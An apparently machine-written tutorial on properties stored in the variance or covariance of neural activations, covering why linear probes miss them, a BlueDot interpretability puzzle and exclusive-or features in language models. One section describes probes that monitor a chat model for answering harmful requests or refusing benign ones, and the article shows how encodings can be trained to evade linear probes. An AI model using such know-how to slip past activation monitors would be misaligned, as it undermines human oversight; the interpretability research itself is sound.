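# Properties encoded in the variance or covariance of neural activations rather than in their mean

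## Means, covariances and what a linear probe can detect

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. The list that one layer computes for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model, is called an activation. In a large language model, an activation has thousands of entries and can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per entry. To find out whether a network holds some piece of information, such as whether a statement is true, researchers collect activations for inputs with and without the property and compare the two clouds of points.

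The usual methods for detecting a property compare the locations of two groups of activations, one with the property and one without. One method subtracts one group's mean from the other's, and another, the linear probe, fits a flat boundary between the groups. But two groups can have the same mean and different covariances. One may be more spread out than the other, or one may stretch along a diagonal while the other is round. If a network encodes a property only in this way, these methods don't detect it, even with a larger sample.

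### The basic quantities

A class is one of the groups of inputs under comparison, and its class mean, μ, is the average of its activations. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from the class mean, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations. It is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

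The covariance matrix Σ of a class has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. It also determines the variance along any direction, which is wᵀΣw for a vector w of length 1. With 4,096 coordinates, a class mean has 4,096 numbers and a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct ones, so two classes with the same mean can still differ in covariance in many ways.

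The difference in means, δ = μ_B − μ_A, is the vector from the mean of class A to the mean of class B. Researchers use it as a detector, by measuring how far an activation lies along δ, and as a steering direction, by adding a multiple of δ to a network's activations to change its behaviour. A linear probe is more general. It computes a score for an activation x, w·x + b, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus a constant, and assigns the input to class B when the score exceeds a cut-off, usually zero. Training chooses w and b to make some measure of error small on labelled examples. Logistic regression, the most common choice, converts the score to a probability and measures error by the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true label.

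AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random example of class B scores above a random example of class A. The curve plots the share of class B above a cut-off against the share of class A above it, as the cut-off moves from high to low. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation. The tutorial *Ready to ROC* describes 0.5 as chance-level performance, which is the standard reading but can mislead when the classes differ in spread.

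A property is mean-coded if its two classes have different mean activations. It is covariance-coded if the classes share a mean but have different covariance matrices.

### Two classes with one mean

The simplest covariance-coded property involves only one direction. Suppose two equally common classes, A and B, are normally distributed along this direction with mean 0, but A has a standard deviation of 1 and B has a standard deviation of 3. About 68% of class A lies between −1 and 1, compared with only 26% of class B, so the difference is easy to see in a plot.

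The difference in means is zero. The AUROC of the raw coordinate is exactly 0.5, because a random value from B minus a random value from A is normal with mean 0, so it is positive half the time. The ROC curve is more informative than its area. At a cut-off of +1.57, 30% of class B and 6% of class A lie above the cut-off. At −1.57, the figures are 70% and 94%. High values therefore point to class B, moderately low ones to class A, and very low ones to class B again. The curve runs above the diagonal at high cut-offs and below it at low ones, and the areas between the curve and the diagonal cancel.

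A rule that ignores the sign does much better. The two bell curves have equal height at x² = (9/4) ln 3 ≈ 2.47, or a distance of 1.57 from zero, so the best rule on this coordinate assigns points farther out than that to class B and the rest to class A. It is right for 88% of class A and 60% of class B, about 74% overall. As a ranking score, the squared coordinate has an AUROC of (2/π) arctan 3, or about 0.80.

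A linear probe has only one cut-off along its chosen direction, so it cannot separate a middle range from both extremes. The same problem arises in medicine. *Generalization of the Receiver-Operating Characteristic Curve* examines haemoglobin in pregnancy, where both low and high levels can cause low birth weight. One cut-off cannot mark out the normal range, and according to the paper, most clinical researchers fit two separate curves, one for each end.

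### The equal-means theorem

In the example, the raw coordinate fails as a detector. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) showed that, for a very wide family of training methods, choosing different weights or switching methods does not rescue the linear probe. The paper is about concept erasure, the editing of activations so that a classifier can no longer recover some concept from them, which requires knowing exactly when an edit has defeated every linear classifier.

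Their answer depends on the idea of a convex loss. A loss assigns a penalty to a score, given the true label. It is convex if its graph never bends downwards, so the penalty for an average of several scores is never more than the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex in the score. The benchmark is a constant guess, which is a predictor that returns the same score whatever the activation.

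According to the theorem, all class means are equal if and only if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss. This holds for two or more classes with any distributions that have finite means.

If all classes have the same mean activation μ and the loss is convex, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. For any weights w and constant b, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss within a class is at least as large as the loss at that class's average score. The score is linear, so its average over a class is the score of the class mean, w·μ + b, which is the same for every class. Guessing this number for every input therefore does at least as well as the probe, and so does the best constant guess.

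Squared error makes the argument concrete. Give class A the label −1 and class B the label +1, and score each point of the example by wx + b. The expected squared error works out as

1 + b² + 5w²

where 5 is the average of the two variances, 1 and 9. Every nonzero weight adds to the error. The best linear predictor sets w and b to zero, which is the constant guess.

To prove the converse, Belrose and colleagues look at the gradient of the loss at the constant guess. With two equally common classes, cross-entropy loss and a constant guess of one half, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is −δ/4. If δ is not zero, a small step of the weights along δ lowers the loss, so the constant guess can be optimal only if δ is zero. This half of the proof needs only cross-entropy. If logistic regression with unlimited data cannot improve on a constant, the class means are equal,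 and a linear probe trained with any other convex loss cannot improve on a constant either.

The same fact is easier to compute as a covariance. The research group EleutherAI shows in a short lemma that the covariance between an activation and a yes-or-no label equals the variance of the label times the difference in means. With balanced classes, the label's variance is 1/4, which is why the slope contains a 4. The class means are therefore equal exactly when the activation has zero covariance with the label, and exactly when a linear predictor is useless. Belrose and colleagues add a fourth equivalent condition, that every linear predictor gives both classes the same average score.

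All of this applies to the underlying distributions, but a researcher has only samples. Two sample means are almost never exactly equal, and when there are more coordinates than examples, a linear probe can usually separate any two sets of points perfectly, even if the labels are random. The theorem predicts that the probe will fail on new data, so a researcher can observe the failure only on held-out examples.

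### Adding squares and products

A quadratic probe is a classifier whose score also includes squares and pairwise products of coordinates. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extended the theorem to these probes and to polynomials of any degree. No quadratic probe can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if the classes have the same means and the same second moments, which are the averages of all products xᵢxⱼ, including the squares. When the means are equal, the second moments are equal exactly when the covariance matrices are, because each covariance is a second moment minus the product of the means.

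The earlier proof extends to quadratic scores because a quadratic score is a linear score on a longer list of inputs, made up of the coordinates and all their products. The class means of that list are the means and second moments of the original activations. For the proof to apply to a score of degree N, the classes must have the same moments up to order N.

In the example, the average of x² is 1 for class A and 9 for class B, so a quadratic probe can use this difference in means. Fitting a straight line to x² by least squares reduces the expected squared error only from 1 to about 0.84, because class B produces some very large squares that a straight line fits badly. Logistic regression on x² does better. The true log-odds of class B at a point x are (4/9)x² − ln 3, which is linear in x², so with enough data the fit recovers the best possible rule. Quadratic discriminant analysis, which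 fits a separate Gaussian with its own covariance to each class, gives the same rule.

Quadratic probes can also miss differences between classes. For example, if one class takes only the values −1 and +1, equally often, and the other follows the standard normal distribution, both have mean 0 and variance 1. Under a convex loss, no quadratic predictor then beats a constant, even though the two distributions are very different. A property can therefore be encoded in aspects of the distribution other than its mean and covariance.

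### Accuracy is a different matter

The theorem covers convex losses, so it does not apply to accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which side of the cut-off a score falls, which means the penalty jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off. This step function is not convex, so Jensen's inequality does not apply, and equal class means do not limit a linear probe to 50% accuracy.

In the running example, the two classes have the same mean, but a linear rule can still classify them with 62% accuracy. The rule assigns everything above +1.57 to class B and everything below it to class A, which is correct for 30% of class B and 94% of class A.

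Logistic regression will not find it. The probe with score x − 1.57 puts the boundary in exactly the right place, but its expected cross-entropy is about 1.29, compared with ln 2, or 0.69, for the constant guess. The loss is high because of the left half of class B. Points at −3 or −6 get strongly negative scores, which assign them to class A with near certainty, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Shrinking the weight makes the probe less confident, and the loss keeps falling until the weight reaches zero.

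A researcher can still get 62% accuracy through the common practice of fitting the probe and then choosing the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy on a validation set. The fitted weight will be tiny and its sign will be due to chance, but either sign works because class B's values extend further than class A's in both directions. With thousands of coordinates, the chance weights are spread over all of them, and the effect shrinks unless class B is wider in many directions. Accuracy slightly above chance is therefore poor evidence that a property is encoded in the mean.

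The size of the effect depends on the ratio of the two standard deviations. For two equally common normal classes with a shared mean, the best rules perform as follows:

| Ratio of standard deviations | Accuracy of best one-sided cut-off | Accuracy of best distance rule | AUROC of squared coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 58% | 66% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 70% | 90% | 0.94 |

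The one-sided cut-off always achieves half of the distance rule's gain over chance, because it uses one tail and the distance rule uses two. The AUROC of the raw coordinate is 0.5 in every row, which helps distinguish a difference in spread from a difference in means. If two normal classes have equal spread and differ slightly in mean, an accuracy of 62% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67. The same accuracy with an AUROC of 0.5 suggests a difference in spread.

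That check relies on the classes being roughly symmetric. Without symmetry, the gap between convex loss and accuracy can be almost as large as possible. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) give the example of a classifier that always assigns the correct label a probability just over one half. Its accuracy is perfect, but its cross-entropy is barely better than that of random guessing. They therefore propose a separate definition of successful erasure that limits accuracy directly.

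*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives a stronger example that needs only one dimension. In a version with round numbers, 99% of the positive class sits at a small positive value M and 1% sits at −1. The negative class is the mirror image, with 99% at −M and 1% at +1. A cut-off at zero classifies 99% of points correctly. At M = 1/99, the rare distant points balance the common near ones and both class means are zero, so the theorem applies and no convex loss leads training to this cut-off. The AUROC of the raw coordinate is still about 0.98. If M is any smaller, the class means swap sides, and training with any of the usual convex losses gives a probe that points the wrong way and misclassifies 99% of points.

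*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) treats outliers as the main weakness of any method that works through class means. It proposes using the Tukey median instead, a central point for data in many dimensions. A point's depth is the smallest number of class members that any flat cut through it leaves on one side, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. If an edit makes the Tukey medians of two classes coincide, every linear classifier misclassifies at least as many points as the smaller of the two medians' depths.

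When classes are symmetric about a shared centre, the depth of the centre is half the class. A linear probe then misclassifies at least a quarter of the points in a balanced set, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%, however much the classes differ in spread. The worst-case guarantee is much weaker, because a class of n points in d dimensions is only guaranteed to have a median of depth at least n/(d + 1), or 25 points for a class of 7,500 in 300 dimensions.

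In an experiment by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, real data looked closer to the symmetric case than to the worst case. They took word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent words, for 7,500 words with a male association and 7,500 with a female one. They then removed the direction of the difference between the two class means, so that the means coincided. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell to 50.6%, close to chance, so outliers gave it no useful signal. A small neural network with one hidden layer still identified gender with 81.6% accuracy, so plenty of information remained. Some of it may lie in the covariance matrices, but a neural network can also use higher moments, and the experiment does not separate the two.

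Quadratic probes have the same gap between loss and accuracy. In the earlier example, where the first class takes the values ±1 and the second is standard normal, no quadratic predictor beats a constant under a convex loss. Yet the rule "first class if x² is at least 1" is right about 84% of the time.

### Spread or correlation, depending on the axes

In the one-dimensional example, the distributions differ in spread. A covariance difference can also appear as a difference in correlation, and the choice of axes determines which one a researcher sees.

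The example can be extended with a second direction, v, at right angles to the first, u. Along u, class A has standard deviation 1 and class B has 3, and along v these values are swapped. Within each class, u and v are uncorrelated. Plotted with u on the horizontal axis, class A is a tall ellipse and class B is a flat one, both centred at the origin.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates p = (u + v)/√2 and q = (u − v)/√2. A linear map P changes a covariance matrix Σ to PΣPᵀ, so in both classes the variances along p and q are both 5, the average of 1 and 9. The covariance of p and q is half the difference between the variances along u and v, which is −4 for class A and +4 for class B. The corresponding correlations are −0.8 and +0.8.

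The distances between activations are unchanged, but the classes no longer differ in spread along either coordinate. They have identical distributions of p and identical distributions of q, so comparing means, variances or histograms one coordinate at a time would reveal no difference. The classes do differ in the product pq = (u² − v²)/2, because p and q tend to have the same sign in class B and opposite signs in class A. A rule that checks only whether the signs match is right about 80% of the time.

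A rotation cannot always hide a difference in spread so completely. Rotating the axes does not change the total variance over all coordinates, so if class B has more total variance than class A, at least one coordinate will have more variance in class B under any rotation. If the totals are equal, some rotation makes every coordinate's variance the same in both classes, and only correlations between coordinates can then distinguish them.

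A property encoded in covariance can always be described as a difference in variance along suitable directions. If two covariance matrices Σ_A and Σ_B differ at all, the variance wᵀΣw differs along some direction w. The eigenvectors of Σ_B − Σ_A (the directions which that matrix only scales) form a full set of axes along which only the variances differ, while the covariances between axes are the same. These axes need not line up with the network's individual units.

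## A property stored as spread along one direction

For its *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained a small text classifier and asked entrants to work out how one hidden layer represents a particular property. Several entrants published solutions in mid-2026, showing that the layer encodes the property in the covariance of its activations. This is close to the simplest case, a difference in spread along one direction.

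The classifier first passes a text through all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an existing sentence encoder that turns it into 384 numbers. A five-layer network then uses these numbers to detect eight yes-or-no features: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. The network gives each feature its own probability, so "Should I eat pizza?" counts as both a question and a text about food. It is more than 95% accurate on every feature.

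The layer has 64 units, and its activations are taken just after a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Linear probes detect seven of the eight features almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.995 or more. For the eighth, country, the linear probe's AUROC is only 0.487, but a probe with one hidden layer reaches 0.987 on the same activations, so the layer holds the information in a form that a linear probe cannot use. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle*, one of the published solutions, includes histograms showing that the two country classes have the same mean.

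### Ruling out simpler explanations

Country might have been a combination of other features. For example, if a text mentioned a country exactly when it mentioned either a food or a person but not both, the layer could store food and person linearly and leave the combining to later layers. The seven other features form 21 pairs, and each pair has three natural combinations (both features, at least one, exactly one), giving 63 candidates. The best candidate matches the country label 51.2% of the time. On 1,500 texts, a match rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so this is no better than chance. The test covers only pairs, but it leaves little reason to look for the explanation in the labels rather than in the geometry of the activations.

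The first clue to that geometry comes from plotting the activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Texts that mention a country lie closer to the centre of the cloud of points than texts that don't.

Assigning each text to the class with the nearer mean gives an accuracy of 49.5%. It is tempting to conclude that the country texts have no common centre, but the test can't show that. The difference between the squared distances to two means is

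‖x − μ_A‖² − ‖x − μ_B‖² = 2(μ_B − μ_A)·x + ‖μ_A‖² − ‖μ_B‖²

Comparing the squared distances from x to the two class means cancels the squares of x, so the nearest-mean rule is a linear probe. It fails whenever the class means coincide, such as when one class forms a tight ball and the other a shell around it.

Vector length carries some signal because country texts have shorter activations on average. As a score for country, it has an AUROC of 0.21, or 0.79 with the sign flipped. But length gives every direction equal weight, so directions unrelated to country add noise. It also measures distance from the origin, which cannot be the centre of the cloud because ReLU outputs are never negative. The gap between 0.79 and the neural-network probe's 0.987 suggests that distance from a centre matters more in some directions than in others.

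A quadratic probe can learn those directions. Its score is xᵀAx + w·x + b, where A is a symmetric matrix of weights for the squares and products of the coordinates. With all 64 coordinates, the probe would have 2,144 weights besides the constant, which is a lot to fit on a small dataset. The solution therefore first reduced the activations to eight principal components, which leaves 44 weights. Logistic regression on these 44 terms has an AUROC of 0.973. The AUROC is 0.86 with only two components and levels off at about 0.99 with twelve.

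### Reading a quadratic form by its eigenvalues

A fitted quadratic probe is hard to interpret from its raw weights, because the products mix the coordinates. Take the score

s = −5x₁² + 8x₁x₂ − 5x₂²

To write it as xᵀAx, put the weights of the squares on the diagonal of A and half the weight of the product in each of the two other places. The eigenvectors of A are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and their eigenvalues, the factors by which A scales them, are −1 and −9. In terms of these directions the score is

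s = −1 · ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − 9 · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

The product term has disappeared. Distance from the centre lowers the score in both directions, but nine times as strongly along (1, −1) as along (1, 1). This difference was not obvious from the weights −5, 8 and −5.

The same rewriting works for any symmetric matrix. If A has eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors qᵢ of length 1, then

xᵀAx = Σ λᵢ (qᵢ·x)²

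The score rises as an activation moves away from the centre in either direction along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, and falls along one with a negative eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues have the same sign, the boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid. Mixed signs give a saddle or a hyperboloid. When one eigenvalue is much larger in magnitude than the rest, the boundary is close to a pair of parallel planes, and only the position along that eigenvector matters. The linear term w·x, if there is one, usually just moves the centre.

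For country, the eight eigenvalues are −8.47, −2.58, −0.927, −0.831, −0.519, −0.463, −0.073 and 0.704. The first has more than three times the magnitude of the second. Because it is negative, the probe gives texts lower scores the farther they are from the middle of the corresponding axis, in either direction.

An axis with a large eigenvalue contributes little to the score if the activations barely vary along it, so the dominant axis has to be tested separately. Used alone, it predicts country with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with about 0.97 for all eight axes together.

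### Sign and size on the food axis

The dominant axis is close to a direction the network already uses, that of the linear probe for food. Mapped back into the 64-dimensional space, the axis has a cosine of 0.87 with the probe direction, an angle of about 29 degrees. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.12 in absolute value. The axis's next largest cosines are with the probe directions for number (0.38) and sentiment (0.33).

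The squared projection onto the food direction, (w_food·x)², predicts country even better than the axis from the quadratic fit, with an AUROC of 0.976. This is a useful check because the food direction comes from a probe trained without country labels.

One axis carries two features. The projection's sign shows whether the text mentions a food, and its magnitude is small when the text mentions a country. The two labels are close to independent, so a correlation between them is unlikely to explain this result. Of the 1,500 texts, 368 mention neither, 386 only a food, 381 only a country and 365 both.

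These four groups form four clusters along the food axis. Texts with neither a food nor a country are at the far left, and texts with only a country are closer to the middle but still left of it. Texts with both are just right of the middle, and texts with only a food are at the far right. The country texts are therefore in the two inner clusters.

Suppose the clusters are equally large and sit at −3, −1, 1 and 3. Food texts, at 1 and 3, average 2 and the others average −2, so food is mean-coded. Country texts are at −1 and 1, and the rest are at −3 and 3. Both groups have mean 0, but their variances are 1 and 9, so country is covariance-coded along the same axis.

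The two classes have the same means and variances as the bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 3, but neither is close to Gaussian, since each consists of two clumps with a gap between them. The quadratic probe still works because it needs only a difference in second moments. The clumps also help, because the squared coordinate is exactly 1 in one class and 9 in the other and so separates them perfectly, whereas its AUROC for the bell curves was only 0.80. The boundary calculated for the bell curves, 1.57 from the centre, falls between 1 and 3, so someone who wrongly assumed Gaussian classes would still classify every text correctly.

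A single cut-off at −2, with everything above it labelled as country, would classify 75% of the texts correctly. That is the highest accuracy a linear probe can reach on balanced classes that are symmetric about a shared centre. Training with a convex loss does not find this cut-off. In the real network, the best linear probe in *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* is only 43% accurate. Accuracy can fall below 50% when a probe fits a small chance difference in the training texts that reverses in the test texts.

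A linear probe can read country again if the food label is known. Among texts that mention food, country texts lie to the left of the others, and among texts that don't, they lie to the right. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* multiplies a projection of each activation by +1 or −1 according to the food label, so that country texts lie on the same side in both groups, and a linear probe then reaches 93%. It calls this dependence on food an exclusive-or.

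### A second dimension

The one-axis account is a good approximation, but Patryk Perduta's *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* shows that it is incomplete. Perduta trained probes that reduce the 64 numbers to a few learned dimensions and then apply a small neural network. The probe is right about country 94.7% of the time with one dimension and 97.3% with two, which is as good as a probe on all 64 numbers.

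In this plane, country texts form four small clusters around the centre, and the others lie farther out. The direction from the centre depends on the combination of food and sentiment. A probe given only this direction identifies food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%. Along the food axis alone, the country texts occupy a segment in the middle, with the others on either side. The second-largest eigenvalue, −2.58, has the sign expected if distance along a second axis also matters.

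A probe can find a pattern that the network does not use, so Perduta also edited the activations and checked the network's output. Each edit moved a text's activation towards or away from the centre of the plane without changing its direction from the centre or the other 62 dimensions. Moving texts without a country inwards switched the network's country answer in 82.1% of cases, and moving texts with a country outwards switched it in 99.2%. The other seven answers changed only about 1% of the time. Adding one fixed vector to every activation could not have this effect. For example, a shift to the right along the food axis at first moves texts without food towards the centre, but moves texts with food away from it.

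Another check uses gradients instead of a probe. For each text, Perduta computed the gradient of the network's country output with respect to the 64 activations, which is the direction in which changing the activations changes the output fastest. Two dimensions account for 97.3% of the variation in these gradients. The plane they span overlaps with the probe's plane by 0.757, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18.

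Replacing every text's position in the plane with the average position cut the network's accuracy on country to 50.1%. Perduta concludes that the layer holds no usable copy of country elsewhere. The drop is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the average position is near the centre, which is the code for "country". The replacement could therefore make the network answer "country" for every text, which is right half the time, even if a fainter copy survives outside the plane. Accuracy on the other features fell by at most about two percentage points, so food and sentiment have copies elsewhere.

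### Whether BlueDot built the encoding in

How much the puzzle reveals about other networks depends on whether ordinary training produced this encoding. BlueDot writes that its network, unlike most, does not represent features linearly, but doesn't explain how this difference arose. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* notes that its analysis of the layers does not show how training produced the weights.

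This layer has 64 units and eight features, so it had no obvious need to store several features in the same directions. That weakens one possible explanation, superposition, in which a network does so because it has too few directions.

Results from the neighbouring layers suggest that the code was designed deliberately. According to *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle*, a linear probe for country has an accuracy of 99% one layer earlier and 96% one layer later. Perduta traced the drop in accuracy between them to the ReLU. Just before the ReLU, a linear probe can read country from 53 of the 64 units with 98.1% accuracy, but the values of these units are negative for nearly every text, so the ReLU sets them to zero. A linear probe on the remaining 11 units is right only 47.6% of the time. The distance code is already present before the ReLU and survives it. There is no evident reason why ordinary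 training would remove a linear copy of country that the next layer then has to rebuild. Perduta expects that BlueDot used adversarial training, in which a linear probe trains alongside the network and the network is trained to make the probe fail at this layer.

*Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature*, by another entrant, offers more direct evidence. The entrant retrained the same kind of five-layer network on the same eight features, at first only to give correct answers. The entrant made three units of the hidden layer follow a sphere in one version and a helix in the other, but the network hardly used them. Country remained linearly readable at that layer, with probe AUROCs of 0.9996 and 0.9997. These fell to 0.57 and 0.67 only after the entrant added several training terms, including penalties for linear readability.

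The retrained networks were not exact copies of BlueDot's, and two versions are a small sample. Still, BlueDot most likely built the encoding in on purpose. If so, the puzzle shows that a network can store a property as spread and use it to produce its answers, but it gives no reason to expect that networks trained only on their task would do the same.

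## A property stored as correlation between two directions

In the BlueDot network, country appears as spread along a single axis. A property can also depend on two axes jointly, so that neither axis alone carries any information about it. The standard example is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true.

### The exclusive-or

Take two independent features, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. For example, a could be +1 for questions and b could be +1 for texts about sport. Suppose a network stores them along perpendicular directions u and v of length 1, so that the activation is

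x = a·u + b·v

and the property of interest is "a equals b". This is the opposite of the exclusive-or, but flipping the sign of a detector for one gives a detector for the other.

The four possible activations are the corners of a square. The class in which a equals b consists of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose mean is (0, 0). The other class consists of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose mean is also (0, 0). The variance along both u and v is 1 in each class. Only the covariance, which is the average of ab, differs between the classes. It is +1 when the features are equal and −1 when they are not.

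Because the classes have the same mean, no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. A line that cuts off one corner of the square can still reach 75% accuracy, because it misclassifies only the opposite corner. The product of the two projections, (u·x)(v·x), equals ab and separates the classes perfectly.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, to p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2, turns the difference in correlation into a difference in variance. When a equals b, p is ±√2 and q is 0, so their variances are 2 and 0; when a and b differ, the variances are swapped. Along p, one class is in the middle and the other is at both ends, much like country on the food axis. Unlike in the BlueDot case, all four activations have the same length, √2, so distance from the centre gives no information about the class. The product ab becomes (p² − q²)/2, a quadratic form with one positive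 and one negative eigenvalue.

The means cancel only if both features are balanced. If a is +1 for 60% of inputs and b stays balanced, the class means along v are +0.2 and −0.2, and a linear probe can use the difference. An exclusive-or can therefore be partly mean-coded just because of which inputs a researcher collected.

### A synthetic test

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, checked the algebra numerically. They used a random affine map (a linear map plus a shift) to place a and b in 64 dimensions, then trained probes on 5,000 points and tested them on 2,000. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.501 for a linear probe and 1.000 for a quadratic one, averaged over five runs. A random map doesn't keep u and v perpendicular or equally long, and it moves the centre away from the origin. The linear probe still fails because the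 two classes have equal means before the map and therefore after it. The test supports their wider argument that polynomials are the natural family of simple probes.

Lee and Kondor also tested the smaller Pythia models, open language models from EleutherAI, on sentences of the form "A is true. B is false. C is true." Linear probes recovered each of the three truth values perfectly at every layer tested. They then fitted polynomials to the three probe scores. Recovering the exclusive-or of A and B required squares and products of the scores, and recovering the exclusive-or of all three required cubic terms. For the three-way case, linear polynomials had AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.48, quadratic ones at most 0.68, and cubic ones 0.999 or more. When the three features are balanced and independent, the two classes of the three-way exclusive-or have the same covariance matrix as well as the same mean,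 so covariance does not encode this property either.

The polynomials took only the three scores as input. If Pythia's activations also contained a separate direction for "A equals B", the scores would not have included it. The experiment therefore shows what is needed to combine the three truth values, but not how Pythia stores their exclusive-or.

### Agreement and policy mismatch

Subject-verb agreement has the same form as "a equals b", because a subject and a verb agree if both are singular or both are plural. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties such as number, tense and part of speech, and applied them to both the subject and the verb, giving 60 scores per pair. They trained small classifiers, called heads, to predict agreement from these scores. A linear head takes a weighted sum of the scores, while a rank-1 product probe multiplies two weighted sums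 and adds a linear part.

| Pythia model | Linear head (AUROC) | Full quadratic head | Rank-1 product probe | Gain of product over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic head does worse than the product probe because it has many more weights to fit and overfits. A much smaller set of inputs is enough to show the effect. On the largest of the three models, a quadratic head that used only the scores for number had a balanced accuracy of 0.863, and a fixed rule that applied thresholds to the probe scores reached 0.805. Both did better than the linear head, which reached 0.705.

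A linear head should be at chance on a balanced exclusive-or, but here its AUROC is about 0.74, probably because singular words are more common than plural ones. If 63% of subjects and 63% of verbs were singular and they were paired at random, most agreeing pairs would be singular-singular, and counting singulars would give an AUROC of about 0.74.

The more serious limitation is that each subject comes from one sentence and its verb from another. Lee and Kondor did this so that a probe could not succeed by recognising that two words came from the same sentence. But Pythia therefore never processed the two words together, so none of its activations could have encoded whether they agree. The target is of degree two by construction. The result shows that a product probe can combine two linearly encoded features into a relation, which is useful for building detectors. It is not evidence that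 a language model stores agreement as a correlation.

Lee and Kondor's other relational property, policy mismatch, is closer to AI safety. It occurs when a chat model answers a harmful request or refuses a benign one, so it is the exclusive-or of risk and refusal. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, 500 harmful and 500 benign requests, each once with a standing instruction to be strict about safety and once with a standing instruction only to be helpful. One linear probe measured risk from the activations on the request (AUROC 0.999), and another measured refusal from the activations on the response (AUROC 0.992). Using these two scores, the product probe predicted mismatch with an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.906 for a linear head.

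The researchers defined this target as an exclusive-or, so it too has degree two. The linear head's 0.906 is surprisingly high and probably reflects unequal frequencies again. If the model seldom refuses benign requests, nearly all the mismatches are harmful requests that it answered, and a linear score that rises with risk and falls with refusal can detect them. The product probe's advantage would then come mostly from detecting the rarer mismatch, benign requests that the model refused.

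### Exclusive-ors that a linear probe can read

The derivation assumed that the network adds a·u and b·v and nothing else. To see what happens without this assumption, write μ(a, b) for the average activation of each combination. With balanced features, the two class means coincide exactly when

μ(+, +) − μ(−, +) = μ(+, −) − μ(−, −)

Switching a from −1 to +1 must move the average activation by the same vector for both values of b, so that the four averages form a parallelogram. If they don't form one, the activation has an extra component ab·w along some direction w, the class means are +w and −w, and a linear probe can detect the exclusive-or. The covariance between u and v still differs between the classes, but an auditor would not need it to detect the exclusive-or.

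Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, found that the parallelogram often doesn't hold in real language models. Rohin Shah had suggested that a model that represents two features linearly will often represent their exclusive-or linearly too, even when it has no obvious use for it. Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it.

Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, true and false statements about the locations of cities. Some contained the word "not", and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". Marks recorded the layer 14 activations at the full stop that ends each statement. Linear probes could detect the speaker's name, the presence of "not", and the exclusive-or of the two, which has no natural meaning. Marks then subtracted the mean activation of the negated statements from each of their activations, and did the same for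 the other statements. After this, linear probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect its exclusive-or with the name and its exclusive-or with truth. In another variant, the inputs were random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed". In every case Marks tried, some linear probe classified the exclusive-or perfectly or almost perfectly.

The finding is not universal. One reader of the post tested a different model on Amazon reviews prefixed with the same two names. Linear probes were more than 90% accurate on the name and on the review's sentiment, but at most 75% accurate on their exclusive-or, which is no better than a line that separates one corner of the square from the other three.

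A later reply used a theorem by Forster to show that linearly representing every exclusive-or of n features, including those of three or more features, takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so it cannot perfectly represent every exclusive-or of 25 or more independent features.

### Why linear probes still generalise

Marks found the result puzzling partly because linear probes often work on data unlike their training data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on inputs where b is always −1. On these inputs ab equals −a, so a and the exclusive-or are equally good predictors, and the probe uses both. Write the activation as a·u + b·v + c·ab·w, where w now has length 1 and is perpendicular to u and v, and c measures how strongly the network represents the exclusive-or. The difference in means on the training data points along u − c·w, and the score of an activation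 along this vector is

a − c²ab = a(1 − c²b)

If c is 1, the score is 2a in training but 0 when b switches to +1, so the probe fails completely. If c is one half, the score drops from 1.25a in training to 0.75a after the switch, so the margin shrinks but the sign is still right.

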